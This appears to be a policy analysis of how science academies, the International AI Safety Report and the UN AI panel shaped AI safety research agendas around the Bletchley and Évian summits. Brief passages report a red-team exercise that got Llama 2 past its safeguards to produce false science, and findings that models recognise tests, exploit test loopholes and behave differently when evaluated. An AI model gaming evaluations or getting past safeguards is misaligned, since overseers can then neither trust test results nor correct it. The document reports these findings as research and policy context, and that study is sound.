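The InterAcademy Partnership concludes that academies and governments are "well-aligned". But the study compares more than a hundred documents across 42 broad themes, and leaders' communiqués cover almost everything, so many matches would occur even if no official had read an academy statement. The method also counts themes rather than recommendations, so an academy call for research hubs and leaders' promotion of AI in small businesses would both count as attention to AI. Bleasdale acknowledges that the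 study can show only correlation, and interviewed nobody who had written or received the advice.

Defenders of the academies can reply that communiqués are a poor measure of their influence. The InterAcademy Partnership argues that officials often consider an academy's point in private discussions or take it up later, even when the leaders' text omits it. Each academy also has links with its government. The French research minister and Canada's chief science adviser both joined the academies in Paris in 2026. Walport had been the British government's chief scientific adviser, and the Royal Society and British Academy took part in official discussions before the Bletchley Park summit in 2023.

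This is plausible, and national ministries control research budgets, so a conversation with a ministry could matter more than a sentence in a communiqué. But the same argument could be made for advice that had no effect. To support it, the academies would need to find a call for proposals, a ministerial instruction or a budget decision that an official traced to an S7 statement. The nearest example is from 2018, when the Royal Society of Canada (2018) reported that the statements had inspired a year-long series of G7 research summits, though these were further meetings rather than funding decisions.

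### The Évian summit of June 2026

In 2026 the academies wrote about brain health, large groups of satellites and the Arctic. They mentioned AI only in supporting roles, such as a tool for brain research. Their requests were more specific than their earlier ones on AI. According to the US National Academy of Sciences, the academies asked for a permanent G7 advisory council on brain health, research into sudden and lasting changes in the Arctic, and an international treaty on the problems satellites cause.

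Four weeks later, on 17 June, the G7 leaders had a working lunch with AI company executives in Évian, France. The official theme was the safe, fast and efficient deployment of AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic attended. This was the first time the heads of these three companies had attended the same G7 summit, according to *The Company They Keep* (Behram, 2026). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that France also invited Salesforce, Meta, the French company Mistral AI and several start-ups.

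Access to the best models was urgent that week because on 12 June the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models on national security grounds, and the company had shut them down worldwide. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) describes how this made the other members more worried about depending on the United States. A statement by scientists about research priorities would not have restored anyone's access, but the people at the lunch could at least discuss the problem.

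The leaders agreed on "sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models, according to Bitter. This resembles the independent testing that the academies recommended in 2024, but the idea could also have come from the AI institutes, the companies or the governments' own advisers. Agreeing to share evaluations does not fund any research. Emmanuel Macron, the host, said AI safety should not be left to technology companies, according to Newsday.

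The guest list is good evidence that the leaders wanted to hear from the people who control frontier models, but much weaker evidence that they had lost interest in scientists. Macron received the academies' presidents in May, and the academies had chosen to write about other subjects after covering AI in both previous years. They settled those subjects before the American order to Anthropic, so they could not have responded to it. Hassabis is also a fellow of the Royal Society, so a strict division between scientists and executives is rather artificial.

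Because the academies did not write about AI, leaders discussing how to evaluate models had no new joint text from them on which tests were reliable or what research was missing. Choosing health did not guarantee a closer fit with the summit, since the leaders' health initiative that Behram singles out was on cancer. An annual process with subjects fixed months ahead suits the Arctic better than AI, where the most urgent question can change in a week.

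### The G20 academies

The academies of the G20 countries, known as S20, have an advantage for international research on AI because they include the Chinese and Indian academies. But their statements have concentrated on subjects such as health, food, oceans and sustainable development. The National Academies list no S20 statement with AI in its title, although some of the texts may mention it. The InterAcademy Partnership has an even wider membership, but its main contribution to this question is the study of statements.

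That study suggests that academies should watch for subjects the leaders are beginning to discuss and offer advice even "while the scientific consensus is still forming". This is sensible for AI, provided the academies say plainly what remains uncertain. The US National Academy of Sciences is leading S20 in 2026 and will lead S7 in 2027, so it will have unusual influence over whether the academies return to AI.

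## The Bletchley Park summit of 2023

In 2023 Britain's national academies had a better chance of influencing a summit than the S7 usually has, because their own government was the host and had made two of them official partners. But they had little time, since the summit was announced less than five months before it began and officials had drafted the main text about two weeks before the start.

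### The organisers and their choice of subject

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023 in Washington, where he was meeting President Biden. In May he had talked to the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, quotes five company executives and no academics. The companies clearly had Sunak's attention months before the academies held their official events in October.

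In August, Sunak named two representatives to prepare the summit. Matt Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, which invests in the founders of new technology companies, and chaired a government agency that funds high-risk research. Jonathan Black was a former deputy national security adviser, according to ITPro's *UK aims to be an AI leader with November safety summit*. They did roughly what sherpas do at the G7. In early September they began talks with other governments and some of the companies, and the UK government published five objectives:

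- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI;
- a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety;
- safety measures for individual organisations;
- areas for possible collaboration on AI safety research, including the evaluation of models;
- a demonstration of how safe AI could do good around the world.

The fourth objective could have led to an agreed list of research priorities, the first of the four stages of coordination.

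Officials focused the summit on frontier AI because they expected the most dangerous capabilities to appear there or in a few specialised systems. They concentrated on misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control, in which an advanced system acts against human intentions. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), other international bodies were already dealing with bias, misinformation and the automation of jobs, and the summit was not meant to duplicate their work. This division of labour was sensible, but it also settled much of the research agenda in advance. A proposal to study software that screens job applicants, for example, would have been largely off topic.

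The programme for 1 November had eight roundtables. Four covered the risks of misuse, unpredictable jumps in capability, loss of control, and the effects of frontier AI on society. In the other four, participants discussed what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. On 2 November Sunak met a small group of governments, companies and experts, while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, met other countries' ministers to agree next steps. The organisers kept journalists out of the roundtables, Computer Weekly reported, so the chairs' short summaries are the main public record of them.

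### The guest list

The UK government planned for about 100 participants, and about 150 came. It published the official list the day before the summit. The list has 120 entries besides the host and gives organisations but no individuals.

| Group | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 27 | United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya |
| Companies and industry bodies | 40 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Tencent |
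| Universities and their institutes | 17 | Stanford, Oxford, Montréal, National University of Singapore |
| National academies | 3 | Royal Society, British Academy, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Other research and civil society bodies | 26 | Ada Lovelace Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, RAND |
| International organisations | 7 | United Nations, OECD, Global Partnership on AI |

The 17 university entries on the attendee list represent 14 universities, because Oxford appears three times and Stanford twice. Half of the 40 industry entries were for organisations headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Three African governments were on the list, and Brazil's was the only one from Latin America.

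Two of the eight roundtable chairs at the summit were scientists. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the roundtable on unpredictable advances, and Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, chaired the one on the scientific community. The other six chairs were three ministers and three people from policy organisations, according to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Adrian Smith, a statistician and the president of the Royal Society, also attended. The best-known scientist associated with the summit is Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The British government asked him to lead a scientific report.

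### The invitation to China

When Sunak announced the summit, his office emphasised work with "likeminded allies", which did not obviously include China. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, visited Beijing on 30 August. On 18 September the Chinese state newspaper China Daily published *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), which objected to anything less than full participation. The next day Britain confirmed that it had invited China. The article probably had little influence on the invitation, because governments seldom settle such matters overnight.

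Cleverly argued that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI while excluding one of the leading countries in the field. But the timing was awkward, because the public had just learned that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for China, as VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit* recounts.

Much of the opposition came from Sunak's own party, according to *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023), a commentary from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House. Liz Truss, his predecessor, wrote to him a week before the summit asking him to withdraw China's invitation. She argued that Beijing regarded AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". According to *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*, she also pointed out that Britain had decided in 2020 to remove the Chinese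 company Huawei's equipment from its 5G networks, partly because of similar concerns. *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reported that others compared the government's position to appeasement.

Sunak replied that no serious AI strategy could omit at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. According to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak*, he still could not say for certain that Chinese officials would come, although Beijing had accepted the invitation. They did come, and China endorsed the declaration. Sunak (2023) said in his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, that this had proved wrong both those who opposed the invitation and those who thought agreement with China impossible.

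He was right about the second group. Truss's objection concerned what the Chinese government wanted from AI, and its signature on a non-binding text does little to answer that. Her argument is strongest against cooperation that would give Chinese officials access to advanced models or security tests, and much weaker against a shared summary of published research, which they could read anyway. The British government seems to have made a similar distinction. Every country at the summit, including China, was to nominate experts for the scientific report, but Sunak described the governments that agreed with companies to test new models as "like-minded".

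### The people left out

On 30 October more than 100 organisations told Sunak in an open letter that the summit was a missed opportunity. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, coordinated the letter with two digital rights groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. Amnesty International and the largest American and European union federations signed it. The signatories complained of a "closed door event" at which the companies that built frontier systems would help write the rules, and said that the government had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They wanted ministers to discuss harms that were already happening, such as algorithms that fire workers or profile people who apply for loans, according to the letter's text on nen.press.

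Clifford had answered for the organisers in early October, saying that Bletchley Park was a small venue and the summit was meant to be tightly focused, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). Places would be split roughly equally among ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and international civil society, and DIGIT quotes him as saying this meant "very tough choices about invitations". The government also held events beforehand, as well as online sessions in which anyone could question Clifford or Donelan.

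The guest list was short because the venue was small, but the government chose to give 40 entries to industry and none to a trade union. techUK, which represents technology companies, was on the list and hosted an official event before the summit. The TUC was neither a guest nor an official partner. In RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a collection of expert views, Stephanie Hare argued that events run by academies and industry bodies could not replace the expertise of unions, children's rights groups and others who deal with the harm directly.

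But she overstated civil society's absence when she called it "noticeably absent". The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which both work on AI's present effects on people, were on the list. So were Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, which had signed the open letter. The letter's description of civil society's involvement as "selective and limited" is more accurate.

The signatories also thought the summit paid too much attention to remote risks. Participants in the roundtable on loss of control agreed that current models posed no existential risk, but found too little evidence to rule one out for future models. That uncertainty is a fairly good reason to do research, but nobody from a union was there to argue for also studying how employers use AI.

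### The academies' advice

The government held 24 events before the summit, and ministers attended most of them. Four of the events had official status. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, hosted the first of these, and the British Academy, techUK and the Royal Society hosted the other three.

| Date in 2023 | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 October | Alan Turing Institute event on AI safety and international collaboration |
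| 12 October | British Academy roundtable |
| 16 October | Date on the draft declaration |
| 17 October | techUK event |
| 19 October | Press reports on the draft and on a plan for a scientific report |
| 25 October | Royal Society workshop; deadline for the declaration's final wording |
| 26 October | Sunak proposes the scientific report in public |
| 31 October | Official summary of the 24 events |
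| 1 November | Governments publish the declaration |
| 2 November | Governments agree to support the scientific report |

The British Academy's event was a private discussion of how AI could serve the public good. The organisers meant its results to go directly into planning for the summit, according to the British Academy (2023), which published a note of the main themes. On 30 October, the academy and University College London also held a public debate about AI and work. The debate was part of the AI Fringe, which the academy describes as a separate series of events for people and subjects with little place at the summit.

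Senior scientists from universities and companies spent a morning at the Royal Society identifying near-term risks from AI across scientific disciplines and considering how likely each was. Attendance was by invitation, and Donelan took part. The society expected the results to "shape discussions held at the Summit", according to its announcement, *Science x AI Safety* (2023).

In the afternoon, postgraduates in health and climate science tried to get around the safeguards of Llama 2, an openly available language model from Meta. Within a few hours they got it to produce false scientific information about climate change and COVID-19. Smith thought this showed the value of scientists and policymakers working with companies on the effects of their models. The exercise was small and covered only one model, but it gave ministers an example of the kind of test that governments might fund.

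The official summary came out on 31 October, when most delegations had presumably finished preparing. It identified a need for "a synthesised assessment" of the evidence from around the world and described Britain as well placed to lead one. Two days later, Britain commissioned Bengio to produce such an assessment. Together, the two documents look like a success for the scientists who had taken part in the events.

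### Whether the advice led to the report

Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported on 19 October, in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, that Britain had already proposed an annual "state of the science" report on AI safety. Academics nominated by the countries at the summit would write it, summarising existing research instead of producing new material. The proposal was in a document that accompanied the draft declaration of 16 October. The plan was in circulation at least six days before the Royal Society's workshop and 12 days before the official summary.

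That document's plan was also very close to what the government finally announced. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), Bengio and a group of academics would summarise the best existing research without producing new material or recommending policies. Representatives of the participating countries would sit on an advisory panel. This was a real change from the earlier plan, in which the nominated experts would have compiled the report. The scientists were also to "identify areas of research priority", a task that Milligan and Deutsch do not mention. Somebody may have suggested these changes at one of the October events, but no published account traces either to the academies.

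The official summary itself gives some reason for doubt. It usually attributes views to "participants" or "attendees", but it states the need for a synthesis as its own view. The reasons it gives are that some participants had asked for a clearer picture of the evidence, and that the wide range of opinions at the events suggested a lack of consensus. The UK government also warned that a statement in the summary might come from a single participant. By 31 October, when officials were writing about the benefits of a global assessment, their prime minister had already announced the plan five days earlier.

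Sunak had made that announcement at the Royal Society only a day after the workshop, so the academies appear more influential than they could have been. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said he was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Canada and France had used the same model in 2018 for the panel that became the Global Partnership on AI. Technology executives were also promoting it. Shortly before the summit, Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made the case for it in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind and ran Inflection AI, one of the companies invited to the summit.

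On 27 October, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out a fuller version, with Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories. It appeared after Sunak's speech, so the published text cannot have been his source, though some of its authors could have talked to officials earlier. Academy fellows could have done so too, since they often advise ministers privately. The Turing Institute and British Academy events took place four days before the date on the draft, which left very little time to devise an international panel and write it into papers for foreign governments. The October events probably gave ministers extra support for a decision they had already made.

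The UK government said in *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, a written statement to Parliament of 9 November 2023, that the discussions had "informed and enriched" its conclusions. This may well be true of the conversation at Bletchley. Some participants in the earlier events had suggested funding joint research on ways to monitor AI models after their release. At the summit, governments and companies agreed that models needed testing both before and after release, so part of the idea had support, but the texts that governments published there did not include the joint funding.

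### What governments promised on research

Sunak's advisers had travelled to China, the European Union and the United States to negotiate the declaration, according to Computing's *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit*. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed it. Chile endorsed it though it was not on the guest list, while New Zealand, which was, did not join until October 2024.

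The strongest statement on research in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is a resolution to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". The participating governments also agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop testing tools and public research capacity, and continue research on frontier AI safety. They named no research questions, budget or deadline, and no body to run the network. Because the network was to include "existing and new" collaboration, a government could keep its promise by continuing what it was already doing.

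The negotiators changed the wording of the leaked draft. The draft called for "clear evaluation metrics", while the final version calls for "appropriate" ones, which leaves more to each government's judgement. The draft also warned that AI systems might seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control. The final text refers instead to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It kept the warning of "catastrophic" harm, which is perhaps surprising for a text that both the United States and China had to agree to.

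Participants in two of the roundtables were more specific about research. Those discussing international action chose three priorities for the next 12 months, including a coordinated approach to safety research and model evaluation. Those in McLean's roundtable wanted research on new model designs that would be safe from the start, and asked for a list of open research questions. The summit did not produce this list, but scientists meeting in Singapore drew one up in 2025.

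Most of the money that ministers mentioned either predated the summit or was meant for something other than safety research. Britain had already put £100 million into its frontier AI taskforce when Sunak announced the summit in June. At the summit, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others announced £80 million in joint funding for responsible AI in Africa, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). That money was for development work. For safety research, participating countries promised state-led work "depending on their circumstances". The British and American governments were setting up AI safety institutes, so the promise had some substance there.

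At Bletchley, governments agreed that frontier AI safety needed research and left Bengio and his colleagues to specify which research. They therefore reached the second stage of coordination, endorsement, without really completing the first.

### The academies' statement afterwards

After the summit, Britain's four national academies (the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Academy of Medical Sciences) issued a joint statement. They welcomed the progress at Bletchley but wanted governments to address near-term risks as well as long-term ones, since near-term harm could erode trust and slow the adoption of useful AI. They also argued that AI was more than a technical subject, and that experts in the humanities, social sciences and medicine should help decide how to govern it, with the public involved from the start.

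In his own account of the summit, Smith warned more bluntly that hype about existential risk could distract people from known problems such as privacy, bias and misinformation. The academies were closer to the unions than to the government on this issue, although they had attended the summit and used politer language.

In the British Academy's *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, the four academies offered their experts' help in identifying and responding to future risks. They wanted a wider range of disciplines involved, but they named no research question for governments to fund first and no specific project that officials preparing for the next summit in Seoul could take to a finance ministry.

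## The International AI Safety Report and the United Nations scientific panel

After the Bletchley summit, Yoshua Bengio and the writers he recruited had to establish what scientists knew about frontier AI and where evidence was lacking. Their work became the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report). In 2026 a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, began similar work at the United Nations, and its members elected Bengio as one of their two chairs. Both bodies write scientific assessments and have no money for research, so they can change what scientists study only by influencing those who fund research.

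### Who controls the Safety Report

Britain commissioned the Safety Report, and its AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) provides the secretariat. Britain agreed with the other participating countries to keep providing it until they settled on a long-term international home (UK government, 2025). The secretariat was still at the institute when the second edition came out in February 2026, though Mila, Bengio's research centre in Montreal, supplied some of the staff. Britain probably bears most of the cost, and the Crown owns the copyright.

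Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair decides the scope, chooses the writers and senior advisers, and makes the final decisions on the text, including its exact wording. These rules date from February 2024, and according to a UK government press release, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) was one of the models for them. Officials wrote the rules for the first edition, but the second followed much the same process.

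Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. Each country invited to Bletchley can nominate one person, and so can the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The nominees meet at least twice during the writing of an edition and comment on drafts. If they cannot agree on a passage, Bengio decides, and a nominee who still objects can have the disagreement recorded in a footnote or appendix. A government therefore cannot remove a finding it objects to, whereas it could remove a phrase from a summit declaration by refusing to sign.

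*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the nominees' role as technical feedback only. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The nominees, the senior advisers, 18 companies and about 30 civil society organisations then reviewed a consolidated text. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which build many of the models the report assesses. The writers considered all the comments and used those they thought appropriate.

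This procedure gives one scientist a great deal of power, and Bengio has strong views on AI risk. In September 2026 he warned the UN Security Council of "an unprecedented threat" from AI (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). But he chose advisers who disagree with one another. For the 2026 edition they included Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks AI could threaten human survival, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is much more sceptical of such scenarios. Their involvement offers some protection against a one-sided text, though the writers could still reject their advice.

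### The editions and the American withdrawal

The report's interim edition had 32 nominees, according to *30 countries to contribute to international scientific report on advanced AI safety*. The OECD joined for the first full edition.

| Edition | Date | Who nominated advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Interim | May 2024 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
| First full edition | 29 January 2025 | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |
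| Second full edition | 3 February 2026 | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |

Bengio's team also wrote two shorter updates between the full editions, the first in October 2025, because AI capabilities were changing too quickly for a yearly report.

The United States is the country missing in 2026. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a list of nominees from that July, still includes a deputy general counsel at the US Department of Commerce. Bengio said the US government commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department did not explain the decision. China remained, represented by Yi Zeng, who had chaired one of the Bletchley roundtables.

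The American decision to stop supporting the Safety Report could not prevent its publication, because no government has a veto, and researchers at Stanford, Harvard, MIT and Princeton still helped to write it. The practical effect is probably to make follow-up research harder to fund, because a programme officer at the National Science Foundation who wants to fund work on a gap in the report can no longer cite US government support for it.

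### What the 2026 edition leaves open

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report is limited to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and his colleagues dropped the first edition's coverage of bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, partly because they expected the UN panel to deal with broader concerns. They kept labour markets and human autonomy.

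The central problem in the International AI Safety Report is the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Research can reduce but not eliminate this dilemma by producing relevant evidence sooner.

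The most important gap for AI safety research is in testing. Models have become better at distinguishing a test from ordinary use, and they more often exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers may miss a dangerous capability before release. Bengio has said that models' written reasoning shows it is no coincidence that they behave differently in tests. Researchers could build tests that models cannot recognise, or look for signs of a capability inside the model rather than relying on its behaviour.

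Scientists also do not know how much AI would help a novice make a biological weapon. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out meaningful help. This is much weaker evidence than showing that the models do help. Finding out whether they do would take careful studies of what novices can do with and without a model. Such studies are hard to run safely, and governments may not want to publish the results.

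The International AI Safety Report found many documented cases of scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is. The gap is mainly in record-keeping, so a government could do a lot to close it by getting police forces and online platforms to count cases in the same way, without funding new computer science research.

The International AI Safety Report also states that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The models that a five-year research programme sets out to study may therefore be obsolete by the end of its second year.

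Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister responsible for information technology, wrote in a foreword to the International AI Safety Report that risk management still had few quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps, which "must be addressed alongside innovation". Because India was about to host the next summit, his statement was close to a government endorsing a research need. But he committed no funding, and the International AI Safety Report did not rank the gaps or estimate the cost of closing them.

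### How the United Nations created its panel

An advisory body convened by Secretary-General António Guterres in 2023 proposed the UN panel. Governments took up the proposal in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments they adopted at a UN summit in 2024. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly passed resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, creating the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments to which the panel presents its findings.

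Under the resolution, 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They must publish a yearly summary of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. They may not cover military AI. This leaves a large gap in any account of research needs, since military bodies fund much of the American government's AI research.

Negotiators disagreed about how much influence governments should have over the panel. Developing countries wanted more say in nominating experts and some role in giving the panel administrative guidance, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. A government that helped choose the experts is more likely to listen to them, but it may also choose people who will say what it wants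 to hear.

UN staff did most of the selection. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to China Daily's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). Guterres announced his 40 nominees on 4 February 2026, and the General Assembly voted on the whole list eight days later.

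The UN General Assembly approved the list of panel members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). The American delegate, who had asked for the recorded vote, called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who its delegate said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

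The American delegate argued about what the UN should do and did not challenge the candidates' scientific qualifications. Two of the panel's 40 members are American. China and Germany also have two each, and 34 other countries have one each.

The UN panel's membership overlaps with the Safety Report's. Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the Safety Report's advisory panel, sits on the UN panel, as do Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, two of Bengio's senior advisers for the 2026 edition. Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee to the Safety Report.

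### The preliminary report of July 2026

The panel first met in March 2026. Its other chair is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Members met in person once, for three days, and held more than 60 meetings online. Ressa said they wrote their text in about a month and a half. They released it on 1 July, five days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. They plan a comprehensive report in 2027, according to *AI development may be progressing too fast to manage risks effectively* (See, 2026).

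The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers seven domains:

- AI science, advances and likely directions;
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture;
- the economy;
- security, systems and the environment;
- human rights, information and democracy;
- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety;
- management, governance and reliability.

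Members also gave seven examples of areas where they could not yet draw confident conclusions. Economists, for instance, have measured how much time AI saves on individual tasks but do not know whether the savings will speed up growth across a whole economy. They also do not know what will happen to employment, though early-career workers may be exposed. The panel thought AI was lowering the expertise needed for an attack with biological or chemical weapons, but did not know by how much or under what conditions an attack would become likely.

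AI's environmental effects are poorly understood, partly because companies do not report energy use, water use and waste in a standard way across the life of an AI system. Researchers also know little about the full effects of AI's supply chain, from mining to discarded hardware. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, such as laws, codes and company commitments, but found little evidence that they work. Finally, studies of individual users rarely follow them for long enough to show how AI changes a society.

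Most of these questions would suit economists, sociologists and political scientists. The Safety Report is more useful to a funder of computer science, though both documents describe biological misuse as poorly understood and existing tests as inadequate. A ministry choosing research subjects could use them together, but it would have to decide for itself whether to fund a study of entry-level jobs ahead of a better safety test.

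Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a discussion of the summer's AI meetings thought views on risk were converging, partly because of the two assessments. Agreement between these two groups of scientists gives less reason for confidence than such agreement normally would, because the groups share a leader and several advisers, and the UN panel's account of the evidence dilemma cites the Safety Report.

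### Why the chairs would not recommend anything

At the press conference on 1 July, a journalist from Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. The question was topical because the US government had just allowed Anthropic to restore the two models it had suspended in June. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the panel's job. If members did so, he said, their work "would become very politicized" and they would find it harder to provide evidence, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

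Ressa added that the panel's restraint made its work usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. She and Bengio both said that scientists supply the facts and governments decide at the Global Dialogue what to do. The panel had little choice about this, because the General Assembly had told it to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

This is a sensible rule for a body whose members come from 37 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran. They would have struggled to agree on a policy in the time they had, and a failed attempt might have prevented their agreement on the evidence. Ressa described that agreement as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", since every finding had to satisfy all of them.

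Members sometimes mix evidence with advice. In the chapter on governance, they write that developers, governments and scientists need more sustained ways to talk to each other, and call a platform at the UN "one promising option". That is close to a recommendation, and it favours the organisation that appointed them. Bengio also campaigns under his own name. In his speech to the Security Council, he urged governments to act, and delegates who dislike his politics may not distinguish between his roles.

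The ban on recommendations also need not cover research. Advising a government to license AI models means taking a side in a political dispute, but advising it to fund better tests mostly does not. In the plan it published at Bletchley, Britain asked Bengio's group to identify research priorities. The February 2024 rules forbid policy recommendations but do not mention research. Bengio's writers could therefore rank the research gaps they find, and the UN panel could probably do the same within its mandate.

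### What the climate panel's experience suggests

The IPCC, founded in 1988, does not prescribe policy or pay for research either, but it has influenced what climate scientists study.

One example involves climate models, the computer simulations scientists use to project future temperatures. The World Climate Research Programme, an international body separate from the IPCC, organises rounds in which modelling centres in many countries run the same experiments and compare results. It has timed several rounds so that the results would be ready for the IPCC's main reports, because the scientists knew when governments would read a summary of their findings. This is the fourth stage of coordination, but it depended on centres that national governments already funded and on a programme that could organise them.

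The other example began in 2015, when governments adopted the Paris Agreement and invited the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Scientists had published relatively little on that level of warming, and many new studies appeared before the panel finished its report in 2018. Governments had shown researchers which question they wanted answered and roughly when, so the IPCC did not have to recommend the research.

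The AI bodies could use both methods. The governments at the Global Dialogue could ask the UN panel a narrow question, such as whether safety tests predict how AI agents behave in ordinary use, and give it two years to answer. The panel wrote in its preliminary report that it was ready to take on new tasks from member states. AI safety institutes in several countries could run the same tests and publish the results before the panel's deadline.

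However, AI changes much faster than the IPCC works. The IPCC's main assessments take six or seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which is long enough for an agency to fund a project and for the scientists to publish. The UN panel must report every year. If it identifies a gap in May, a university group will probably not have a grant by the following May, and by then companies may have replaced the relevant models. Annual reports therefore suit questions that government institutes can tackle within months.

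Access to models is also harder to get in AI than in climate science. Publicly funded centres build most of the important climate models, so their scientists can agree to run an experiment. Companies own the leading AI models, and they are not obliged to give researchers access when an assessment raises a question.

The two AI bodies also differ from the IPCC in not asking governments to approve their text. The IPCC's line-by-line approval is slow and lets governments weaken the summary, but it also makes it awkward for them to reject the findings later. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a milder process for the UN, in which a council could review the annual report and add footnotes. Going without approval probably makes the AI bodies' reports more candid, but a finance ministry can ignore a gap that its own officials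 never accepted.

The clearest sign so far that the Safety Report has influenced research is that scientists meeting in Singapore in 2025 based a list of research priorities on it. Some people also carry ideas from one body to another. Yi Zeng, China's nominee, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who informally reviewed the 2026 edition, were among the leaders of the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report from a Chinese-led organisation. It proposes that countries coordinate their safety evaluations so that the results are comparable, and that they work together on verification, incident reports, AI agents, open models and training. These proposals are closer to a programme than either assessment is, but they concern governance more than research, and they might have been made without the Safety Report.

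### The dispute over independence

A week after the UN panel released its text, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argued that the panel had not shown itself to be independent of governments or industry. The five researchers, at Umeå University in Sweden, said they had no evidence that anyone had captured the panel, but objected that readers could not check. Virginia Dignum had sat on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

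Several of the critics' points concern money and personal interests. The panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for financial and in-kind support, but gives no amounts or conditions and publishes no declarations of members' interests. The European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC has a standing committee that reviews them confidentially. The critics wanted the panel to follow the agency's more open approach, pool its funding, and separate itself more firmly from the UN's digital office, which has its own policies to promote.

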